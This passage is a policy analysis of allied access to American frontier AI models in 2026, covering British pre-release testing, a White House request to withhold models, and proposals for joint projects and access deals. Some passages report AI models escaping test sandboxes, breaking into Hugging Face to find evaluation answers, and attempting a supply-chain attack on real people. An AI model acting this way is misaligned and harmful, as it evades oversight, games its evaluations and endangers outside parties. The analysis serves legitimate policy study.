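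The arrangement is voluntary, so a developer could show a new model to the Australian or British government on the same day as the US government. But after the June suspension, it would have to weigh Washington's likely reaction. RUSI argues similarly that the US government can command what companies now offer voluntarily in the 30-day review.

### What the Five Eyes did as a group

When the five countries' cyber agencies issued their joint warning about frontier AI in late June, the US government was denying the other four countries access to two of the models. The agencies could agree on the threat without equal access to the tools for dealing with it.

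In August, ministers from the five countries went further and committed to "timely access to frontier models". This is the closest the Five Eyes have come to making access to AI part of the partnership. The four junior members can quote the commitment when they think they have waited too long, and an American representative has now agreed that delay is a problem.

The phrase is a much weaker commitment than the UKUSA agreement, which requires each side to share intelligence continuously and without a request. "Timely" could mean a day or three months. "Access" could mean testing a model before its release, using it to defend a hospital, or buying it along with everyone else. The words "frontier models" also don't entitle anyone to a restricted model such as Mythos 5, since Fable 5 is a frontier model too.

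Ministers also do not own the models. Under UKUSA, GCHQ and the NSA exchange material they hold themselves, whereas a US official who wants to give Australia a model has to persuade a private company to supply it. The US government has more direct power over whether supply is blocked. It could promise not to block a company willing to supply an ally, or to give notice before suspending access, but "timely access" does not amount to either promise.

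If Britain's AI Security Institute still did not have Mythos 5.1 in September, the first sign of how the commitment works in practice was not encouraging.

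## British pre-release testing of American models

Britain's AI Security Institute did not have Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, as its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged. The institute had a stronger claim to the model than an ordinary customer because its staff test American models before public release and share their findings with the developers and the British government. This work is the closest thing in AI to what the junior members contribute to the Five Eyes.

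### Voluntary access

Britain set up the institute in November 2023, within its science and technology department. The institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to evaluate their models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). It also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. These arrangements are voluntary, and the institute could not compel a company to share a model without a new law, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

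In 2024 the institute and its American counterpart, each then called an AI Safety Institute, signed an agreement to test advanced models together, share research and access to models, and exchange expert staff, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. The terms resemble UKUSA's. But neither institute owned a frontier model, so they could share access only as far as the companies allowed.

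### The evaluation of Mythos Preview

The institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said that month that many other countries were interested in the results.

The first part of the evaluation used "capture the flag" challenges, which test specific skills in isolation by having a model break into a target system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

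The second part tested whether the model could combine those skills. The institute had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that people would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The model was still making progress near that limit, so the institute expected it to do better with more tokens.

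Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the systems that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the testers learned little about how it would handle the industrial systems.

These networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no security staff, and the model started with network access and faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once it had access to their networks, but that it might not succeed against well-defended ones.

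In May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the test The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and another, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The institute has run the same kinds of test since 2023, so it can compare new models with old ones, as Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

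### Who uses the results

Developers get an outside opinion from a government body that does not compete with them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two sets of British results, one on whether the model behaves as intended and one on how well people can monitor it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release.

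There is less public evidence that the US government relies on the institute. Some evaluators in the United States use Inspect, the institute's free testing software, and American officials can read the many results the institute publishes. But the US government has its own testers and its own 30-day early access to new models, so it can use British results as a second opinion without depending on them.

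### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. The company said that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to add partners at home and abroad. By 9 September the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had let similar American bodies test the model but not the British institute (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

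One possible reason for the exclusion was an accident during a hacking test at the institute in July. Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or suppliers they rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later experiments the model often decided on poor grounds that its targets were simulated, with similar results for other companies' models. Anthropic had not explained the exclusion or connected it with the July findings, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026).

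On 24 September Politico gave a different explanation, reporting that the White House Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and added, "Because they're American companies".

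A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment and the White House did not reply. Anthropic's limits on Mythos 5.1 and de Zoete's acknowledgement are on the record, while the account of the White House request comes from unnamed officials.

The senior official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But OpenAI published the British results on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day it released the model, so the institute must have had access before then. American agencies may have finished early enough for the British to test the model before release, or the two companies may have understood the policy differently.

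The security argument has some merit, because wider sharing makes a leak more likely and American defenders would want to fix their own systems first. But Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the institute, told the Guardian in October that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, withholding a model from a British government laboratory removes only a small part of the risk. Withholding it also leaves Britain less time to warn its own companies.

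### The reported reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had decided to let the institute test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind again, after private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*).

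The institute was without Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days, counting from the model's release on 1 September. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories.

The institute was certainly working with OpenAI again by 1 December, if it had ever stopped. That day it published tests of a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that the public cannot use, with the hacking safeguards switched off. OpenAI had released the model two weeks earlier, so the results alone do not prove that the institute had it before release. OpenAI did share it with at least one outside tester before release. SecureBio (2026) dates its own access to 26 October in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*.

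It is harder to tell whether Anthropic has resumed pre-release access. The AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that its December tests covered three OpenAI models and that it expected to test other companies' models in future. It may already be testing an Anthropic model privately. But the only model it is known to have missed was Anthropic's, so the public evidence that Britain has regained access is weakest for the company where it lost it. The institute could apply for Mythos 5.1 under the tiers Anthropic opened in October, but it would then be testing a model that others were already using.

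The December results show what Britain stands to lose. The simulated network, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The network again had no security staff watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

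### Expertise and permission

Britain's expertise may have given it enough leverage to recover its place. Developers would struggle to replace three years of comparable results, and Narayan could cite those results when he lobbied Washington. Britain's request for an exemption from the June suspension had failed, but its later lobbying on behalf of its testers apparently succeeded.

However, American policy was also changing. On 9 October, two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Reuters described the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work. Despite what Narayan said, the administration may have readmitted British testers because it had become more interested in oversight.

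Expertise did not protect the institute in September either. Its work was as useful then as it had been in the spring, but Anthropic appears to have complied with the White House anyway. In July, Constantin (2026) had already described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models, in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take its access for granted, and the evidence supports them, since Washington can refuse access even though Britain's expertise gives it a good argument.

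The institute is also in a weaker position than GCHQ, which could keep collecting intelligence without the NSA. If the institute lost access to closed American models, it could no longer test them. It could still study open-weight models, which by its own measurements are four to seven months behind in hacking ability.

American developers can also use American testers. SecureBio, a non-profit, found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with some safeguards removed, rarely refused to help users evade biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request in the test. But the British institute has a connection to an intelligence agency, which few non-profits could offer. It designed its harder simulated networks in consultation with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre.

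A British law requiring companies to submit their models for testing would strengthen the institute's claim against a reluctant company. But a developer facing conflicting demands from British law and the White House might delay releasing its model in Britain.

### Canada, Australia and New Zealand

Canada launched an AI safety institute in 2024, and Australia announced one in 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain, so having an institute is unlikely to be enough to earn early access. Newcomers can use Inspect, the same software the British use, which makes an institute cheaper to start. But a developer gains little from a second set of the same results, and each extra tester takes up its staff's time and adds to the risk of a leak.

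Australia, Canada and New Zealand would do better to offer something that British and American testers lack, as New Zealand did for the NSA with its Waihopai station. Australia and Canada might specialise in testing whether a model can help someone attack mining and energy equipment, and New Zealand in testing whether its safeguards still work when someone writes in Māori. This work could get them into particular tests, but it probably would not bring the broad access that Britain has had.

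They could also post staff to the British institute, as Five Eyes agencies do with one another. This would cost less than building three complete institutes, and the staff would bring the methods home. Kendall named Canada, France and Germany as countries Britain wanted to work with on AI security. But a Canadian tester in London would need permission from Britain, the developer and probably Washington. If the White House repeated its September request, Canada would lose access along with Britain.

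## Proposals: guaranteed access or a jointly built model

Several writers have proposed ways to give allies firmer access to frontier models than British testers had in September 2026. Most suggest that an ally offer the United States or its companies something valuable in return for access. Others suggest that the allies pool their money and build a frontier model themselves.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, sketched an early version in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He imagined two tiers of countries around an American project. Close democratic partners would help develop the most powerful systems. A wider group would share the peaceful benefits in return for promising not to develop such systems.

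### A joint project under American control

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) described the inner ring in much more detail. Allied governments and the big Western AI companies would buy chips together and train frontier models in a partnership led by the United States. He based the idea on the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which produced the F-35 and sorted its foreign partners into three tiers. The tiers reflected how much the partners paid, how much technology they received and how early they got the aircraft.

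The US government would make the decisions after notifying or consulting the other governments. Belfield considers letting the governments vote but thinks this would risk deadlock or the US being outvoted. The data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them and vet the staff. The strictest vetting could exclude people with close family in hostile states, and staff might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones. Belfield expects such rules to slow research and make recruitment harder.

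Partners could use the finished model in two ways. Their users could send requests to a central service, as with ordinary hosted access. Alternatively, the partnership could send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which would adapt the model and run it for national users. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations. Inspectors would check that the licence holders did not copy the weights or retrain the model for dangerous purposes.

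An ally would be paying for a project it did not control. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and after the war the United States denied them the bomb. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles, even though Turkish companies were making parts for the aircraft.

Belfield answers that the United States needs Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese chips, and British and Canadian researchers. Allies could withhold these and, in the extreme, start a rival project. He admits the threat is not very credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China. He also scores the partnership against a purely private and a purely American project. It comes first on five of his seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. It has probably become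 less feasible since 2024, because sharing the cost was one of his main reasons for Washington to include allies, and American companies have since raised enormous sums without them.

### Data centres in return for access

Leicht proposed a cheaper arrangement, compute-for-access, in the June 2026 80,000 Hours interview with Reed. An ally would help an American laboratory build a large data centre quickly. In return, the laboratory would promise customers in that country the same models it sells to customers in the United States.

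The strength of a country's offer depends on how quickly it can build. Laboratories don't have enough computers to serve their customers, and some would like to spread their political risk beyond the United States, but they won't wait four years for the capacity. Leicht thinks a country that could deliver a gigawatt within one to two years would have a strong offer. A financial model from his colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment supports this view. Carnegie (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, and finds that energy prices and tax breaks matter less. A country with fast permits could therefore have more to offer than one with cheap electricity.

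Leicht knew of no deal on these terms when he spoke. The United Arab Emirates had struggled to get permission to import the chips at all, so it was in no position to ask for more. A Norwegian project had the beginnings of such a deal, but OpenAI partly withdrew and Microsoft took over.

He advises allies to negotiate with the laboratories, because the US government can bring unrelated disputes into negotiations. In December 2025 it introduced food safety standards into talks on its technology agreement with Britain. But OpenAI also backed out of its part of the British plan, citing copyright rules and energy prices, so a company's promise is not obviously safer than a government's.

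Reed objected that a laboratory would be powerless if Washington ordered it to stop. He cited a report in Wired that Anthropic had helped provoke the June cut-off by giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials alleged had ties to China. Leicht replied that the cut-off did not breach equal access, since nobody could use Fable 5. Everyone did lose access, but the order barred only foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, a British customer with a compute-for-access contract would have lost the model while its American competitor kept it.

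His better reply is that a laboratory with billions of dollars' worth of computers in Britain would press Washington to exempt the country. And if the US government is content for every American company to use a model, it can hardly have a serious security objection to British companies using it.

This reasoning applies only to ordinary commercial models. For a restricted cyber model, or for whatever the US government itself uses, Leicht thinks data centres would not be enough. Recipients would also have to meet American security standards, including limits on their ties to China. An ally could gain commercial access by providing land and power, but closer access would require common security rules, much as it does in the Five Eyes.

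Reed also doubted that people would welcome the data centres. Leicht describes a data centre as a box with a computer in it that somebody else has paid for, but the protesters against the Pax Silica hub in the Philippines apparently don't share that view.

### Priority for trusted allies

Besides priority or tiered access, the United States Studies Centre wants a rule on suspensions. Independent experts would examine any reported way around a model's safeguards and recommend fixes. The United States would then block a model only on evidence that others could verify. Australia's new AI safety institute and its counterparts elsewhere could contribute to this work.

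Under that rule, the US government would have had to show outside experts the Amazon researchers' findings in June. Because the same technique apparently worked on weaker models too, those experts might well have recommended a new safeguard instead of a suspension.

The difficulty is that Australia would be asking for a favour. The United States Studies Centre replies that the United States would also benefit, because an ally with the best models can protect its own infrastructure and grow the economy that pays for its defence. It adds that hoarding models makes the United States look like an unreliable security partner. These are good reasons for Washington to share, but they give Australia no remedy if it doesn't. The Centre itself cites Dean Ball, who advised on Trump's AI strategy and expects an informal American licensing system with no consistent rules. Priority would mean little in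 such a system, and Australia's could change with each new model.

### Which proposals require an ally to forgo its own model

| Proposal | What the ally gives | What it gets | Must it forgo a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's outer ring | Restraint and safety commitments | Peaceful benefits | Yes |
| Belfield's partnership | Money, chips, researchers, strict security | Hosted access or licensed weights | Not formally, but it could lose the chips to build one |
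| Leicht's compute-for-access | Fast sites and power for data centres | The same models as US customers | No |
| United States Studies Centre | Help with collective security and testing | Priority or tiered access | No, though the Centre advises against building |

Belfield explicitly rejects a ban on other projects, but would have chipmakers sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else for a specified period. National developers could join the partnership, build on its models or train smaller ones. A French company, for example, could still legally train a frontier model but might not be able to buy the chips it needed.

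Only Aschenbrenner's outer ring offers access directly in exchange for restraint. Leicht and the United States Studies Centre think most allies would waste their money building a frontier model, so they see no need for allies to promise not to build one in return for access. An ally can also be restricted without signing a treaty. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones.

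### The case for building a model together

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues against depending on American or Chinese models. Its authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and researchers from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. If mid-sized economies adopt foreign models, it argues, the supplier's government can restrict the service, copy sensitive data or keep the best versions for itself, but if they avoid those models, they fall behind economically and militarily.

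Their solution is a partnership that pools computing power, data and researchers. The cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people will use it, so ten countries can share one training run and each pay a fraction. They project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the computers for it $20.6 billion. They also calculate that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the available talent, since it would count a Canadian who has spent ten years at an American laboratory and may not want to leave.

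*The Moonshot* (2026) gives a rough breakdown of Leicht's much higher estimate, $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Estimated cost over four years |
|---|---|
| 3 million chips in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Keeping voters on side, for example with energy subsidies and payments to host regions | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
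| Renting computers and taking over public supercomputers | $25 billion |
| Electricity, grid improvements and power stations | $13 billion |
| Foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The political payments exceed the wage bill, although the wage bill includes $2.5 billion for about seven founders.

The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Abecassis and colleagues project the cost of one training run and one computing cluster, and hope that clever methods will make up for a smaller budget, as they did for DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. Leicht includes four years of experiments, coding agents and repeated training, and thinks a cheaper new method is unlikely. The available information on OpenAI's 2024 spending supports Leicht, since final training runs took only about a tenth of its research computing. If he is right, the blueprint's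 budget would pay for a model, but the partnership would not stay at the frontier for long.

Brookings, an American think tank, doubts that a coalition could compete even with the budget Leicht proposes, noting that five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI. It recommends that mid-sized countries concentrate on regulated and critical uses where control matters more than cost. Leicht would reply that much of the companies' spending pays for computers to serve customers, and a new project would have few of those at first. His budget works out at $125 billion a year, not far below the average for the five companies, so the sum isn't absurd, but it is less clear that governments would keep paying it.

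### Who would join, and what Washington could do

Leicht thinks the most likely founders are the European Union, Canada and Australia. He expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to prefer relying on their own ties with Washington, at least until access is cut off once or twice more. The project would therefore divide the Five Eyes, with two of the four junior members inside it and Britain outside.

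The United States could try to break up the joint project by offering one member data centres and an exemption from export controls. Leicht therefore proposes that each government commit its money irrevocably on the first day. Washington could also retaliate in other areas, including intelligence cooperation, which Leicht specifically mentions. Australia might then have to weigh a share in an unbuilt model against the intelligence reports it receives every day.

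Leicht would have the members keep American chips coming by threatening to restrict Dutch chipmaking machines and, if the East Asian countries joined, memory chips. He hopes Nvidia, which needs those supplies and likes having many customers, would argue for the project in Washington. He calls this a highly risky bet, because an ally that uses its best leverage to protect the project can't also use it to bargain for access.

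Even if everything went well, the first frontier model would arrive about two years after the launch, and members would depend on foreign models until then. Leicht himself expects none of this to happen. He prefers compute-for-access and would change his mind if the United States blocked such deals or stopped exporting chips to allied data centres.

### Whether building would be safer

In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey make a different case for a joint model. They point out that a country with guaranteed access to an American model still has no say in how the company trains it, tests it or paces its development. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, to look for the answers to their evaluation. Anthropic then found three cases in which its models had got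 into outside organisations' systems from tests that should have had no internet connection. A compute-for-access contract would not have prevented any of these incidents.

They argue that a partnership of democracies could reward honesty in training and would be under less pressure to release models quickly, but concede that it would not automatically put safety first. Leicht's project, at least, would be racing to catch up, and it would add another developer testing dangerous models. Its members would also remain exposed to accidents at American laboratories. Britain has arguably had more influence on those laboratories by testing their models than it would have had by building a competitor, though that influence depends on the laboratories allowing the tests.

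Their more practical contribution is a way for members to pool computing power. Europe has about a tenth of the AI computing power of the United States, spread over many sites. Newer techniques let data centres in different countries work on the same training run, so members could combine what they have without putting it all in one place. Nobody has yet demonstrated the most promising of these techniques at the scale of the largest models, and pooling does not increase Europe's total supply of chips.

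### British and European plans in 2026

British and European governments have started to spend money on independence, but nothing like the amounts in Leicht's table.

In June Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a £400 million plan for British AI (City AM, *Britain's first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing as Starmer unveils £400m*). The start-up Cosine is behind Lumen Sovereign, the sovereign model that BAE Systems and others are helping to design. HSBC and BT also back it. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cosine plans to train the model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard-AI has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, compared with the 3 million in Leicht's estimate.

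The government's science advisers warned in October that Britain risked becoming a "high-value AI customer", according to *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* (Daws, 2026). Five days after that article was published, HM Treasury promised another £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies and £120 million for the AI Security Institute (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The package aims to reduce dependence on other countries, but its new biosecurity laboratory will receive up to £200 million in credits for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* puts the government's sovereignty plan at £1.1 billion, which is roughly what Anthropic spends on computing in two weeks.

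The European Commission has changed its position more than once. In 2025 it described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. In September 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*). By November she was saying that the EU needed €500 billion, partly from private sources, for computing power, top models of its own and other investments (trend, 2026, *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb*). That is close to Leicht's figure, but it was an estimate of need, not a budget.

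Actual projects are smaller. In July the EU invited bids for seven AI "gigafactories", as Euronews reported in *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). If each got about 100,000 chips, as earlier plans proposed, the seven together would have less than a quarter of the chips Leicht thinks a frontier project needs.

On 2 December seven European countries launched EFAI, a non-profit research laboratory that the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) presents as a historic step for sovereign European AI. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years and governments will contribute computing time, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and expects work to start in the second quarter of 2027. EFAI is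 the closest project yet to the multinational laboratory that Abecassis and colleagues wanted. But it has well under 1% of the money Leicht thinks necessary, so it is more likely to produce useful research than to compete with the American leaders.

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht warns against this kind of compromise, arguing that a government that has put a few hundred million into its own "frontier" project will keep waiting for results instead of negotiating for access, because admitting failure would be embarrassing.

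### Open-weight models as a fallback

An ally that lost access to American models could fall back on open-weight ones. In 2026, the best of these trailed the closed frontier by about four months on average and by four to seven months in hacking ability. That gap might barely matter for drafting documents or writing ordinary software, but it would matter more for defending a bank against an attacker with the latest model.

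These figures leave out laboratories' unreleased models, so a country relying on open weights is further behind the US government and its closest partners than the averages suggest.

The supply of open models may not last, either. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to stop their release once they become dangerous enough. Some licences already restrict use; Meta's Llama licence, for example, prohibits most military applications. Chinese companies publish most of the best open models and could stop once other countries rely on them. Followers also learn by studying the leaders' public models, which they can't do with a model that Washington keeps secret.

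Reed suggested that allies could solve part of the problem by funding a strong open-weight model of their own and presenting it to Washington as an alternative to the Chinese ones. Leicht thought the Americans would hate it, because anything dangerous an American model could do would be available to every terrorist group a few months later, and American companies would have only those months to sell a model before a free one undercut it.

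He is more favourable to a modest closed fallback. European countries could jointly keep a company such as Mistral going, a few months behind the frontier, in case they are cut off from American models. The risk is that governments then force their own ministries and industries to use it, which would cause part of the damage they feared from a cut-off. The fallback would be useful in a short dispute, but much less so in Leicht's worst case, in which the United States keeps the decisive models to itself for years.

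### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how much depends on how long a cut-off lasts and how good the fallback is. The inputs are illustrative except the 18-day duration, which matches the June suspension, and the price of the joint model, which is Leicht's guess.

Suppose access to American frontier models is worth $40 billion a year to a country (V). Each year there is a 30% chance of a cut-off (p = 0.3). The cut-off lasts for some share of the year (d), during which a fallback preserves some share of the value (f). Then:

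Expected yearly loss = p × d × (1 − f) × V

| Length of cut-off | Value the fallback preserves | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days (d = 0.05) | 80% | $0.12 billion |
| One year (d = 1) | 80% | $2.4 billion |
| One year (d = 1) | 40% | $7.2 billion |

The joint model costs $125 billion a year, so a country with a 5% share would pay $6.25 billion. That is about 50 times the expected loss from cut-offs like the one in June, and more than the expected loss from a year-long cut-off if open-weight models can do 80% of the work as a fallback. The share pays for itself only when cut-offs are long and the fallback is poor. With a 30% chance of a year-long cut-off, it breaks even if the fallback preserves about 48% of the value.

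For most allies, this favours spending on the fallback first. Raising f from 40% to 80% saves $4.8 billion a year in the year-long case, and a country may be able to achieve that increase for much less by keeping open models installed, tested and supplied with chips.

The formula leaves out the harm from threats that are never carried out. If the United States threatened to withdraw access during a trade dispute and the ally gave way, the loss under the formula would be zero, even though the concession might have harmed the ally more than losing access would have. A country that fears such threats has a reason to build a model even if it never expects to lose access.

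The calculation also assumes that the joint model succeeds. If it had an even chance of reaching the frontier and was useless otherwise, the same $6.25 billion would save an average of $3.6 billion a year in the worst case in the table, and nothing while the model was being built. But a successful project might earn revenue, and each member would own part of a valuable company.

### What would make a promise of access credible

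Leicht distinguishes three risks for a country that imports AI: the supplier may raise prices, limit supply when computing power is scarce, or cut the country off. A contract protects fairly well against price rises, especially if the customer can switch to another company's models. It protects less well against limits on supply, because a laboratory can blame a shortage that outsiders can't check, as oil exporters sometimes do. It does very little against a cut-off ordered by Washington, since no American company will break an export control to honour a contract.

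A host country could still make a cut-off less damaging by insisting that the data centre on its territory run other models for local customers if the American laboratory stopped serving the country. The laboratory would then lose computing power as well as customers, giving it another reason to object to the cut-off in Washington.

Unlike a contract, a treaty would bind the US government. It could supply the notice period, the list of permitted reasons for cutting off access and the arbitration that UKUSA lacks. But the Senate would have to approve it by a two-thirds majority, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties before. Almost any treaty would have an exception for national security, the reason the Commerce Department gave in June. Because companies own the models, the government could promise only not to obstruct a sale. A treaty would help most in unrelated disputes, because a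 president who cut off Canada over tariffs would clearly be breaking it.

Keeping the weights on allied soil would protect an ally for longer if the ally controlled them. Many arrangements that put weights there would not give it that control. When an American company runs its model in a data centre near Sydney, the weights are in Australia, but the company can delete them from California. Belfield's licensed national bodies would hold the weights themselves and could keep running the model after a quarrel, at least until it became outdated.

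Belfield describes chips that would need regular, digitally signed permission to keep working, so that stolen ones could be disabled. If the United States required such chips in allied data centres, it could stop a model from running there even though it could not take back the model's weights.

Developers would also worry about theft. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute, and that only the top two protect against determined states. An ally that wanted the weights would have to show that it could guard them better than the developer did.

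Mutual dependence does not rely on anyone keeping their word. In *Building liberal compute*, Grimm suggests that the United States would find it harder to restrict European access once several companies had their computers in Europe. In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, guywj takes up Judith Dada's proposal to combine what each ally supplies: chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, memory from South Korea, energy from Canada and Norway, and industrial data from Germany. The allies would use this leverage to bargain for American models instead of building their own. Washington could probably pressure any one of them into giving way, but would have more trouble with all of them at once.

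New Zealand's experience after 1985 supports the general idea, since signals intelligence sharing survived partly because the five agencies had become so hard to separate. The June cut-off shows its limits. Leicht believes that American officials did not seriously consider the effect on allies. South Korea's memory chips were already essential to American AI, but this gave no protection, because no one had connected the chips to access and Seoul was not going to stop exports over an 18-day suspension. Such leverage works against a long cut-off that the United States has thought about, but for a sudden one, an ally would do better to have an American company with its own money at stake and direct contact with the Commerce Department.

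An ally that wanted real assurance of access would probably need data centres that American companies would hate to lose, a contract that tied those data centres to access, and a model it could run alone for as long as a dispute lasted. A treaty would also be worth having, but it would be the hardest of these to get.

### How the United States could check a promise not to build

A promise to forgo frontier AI would be easier to check than most promises not to do something, because training a frontier model takes huge amounts of chips and electricity. Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique number and recording each change of owner. Auditors would visit a random sample of sites to check that the chips were there. They would not have to count every chip, because a frontier project needs so many.

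They could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. If the chip had been moved to another continent, the reply would arrive slightly too late. Data centres would report how they used their chips, and inspectors could compare the reports with what they found.

Knowing where chips are does not show what they are used for. This is a particular problem for compute-for-access, because an ally that hosts a gigawatt of American AI hardware has much of the equipment it would need to break a promise. An American company operating the site will know whether someone is training a model there, but if the ally operates it, the United States would have to rely on usage reports or put its own staff in the building. The methods that Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe for training one model across several countries would make a violation even harder to detect,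 because no single site would need to look suspicious.

Checking an ally's chips would also not show whether it was contributing to someone else's project. Australia could do no large training runs in its own data centres but send money and researchers to a laboratory in Paris. Any agreement would have to specify whether that counted, and define "frontier" in a way that changed as models improved. An exemption like the one for model weights in the 2025 Diffusion rule could let an ally train any model that used no more computing power than the best open-weight model.

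The United States could punish a breach by withholding chips or models, but allies have no comparable way to check American promises. Belfield's wider plan would partly correct this by having an international agency monitor frontier training in every participating country, including the United States. The United States would then have to let foreign inspectors into the laboratories it was asking its allies to rely on.
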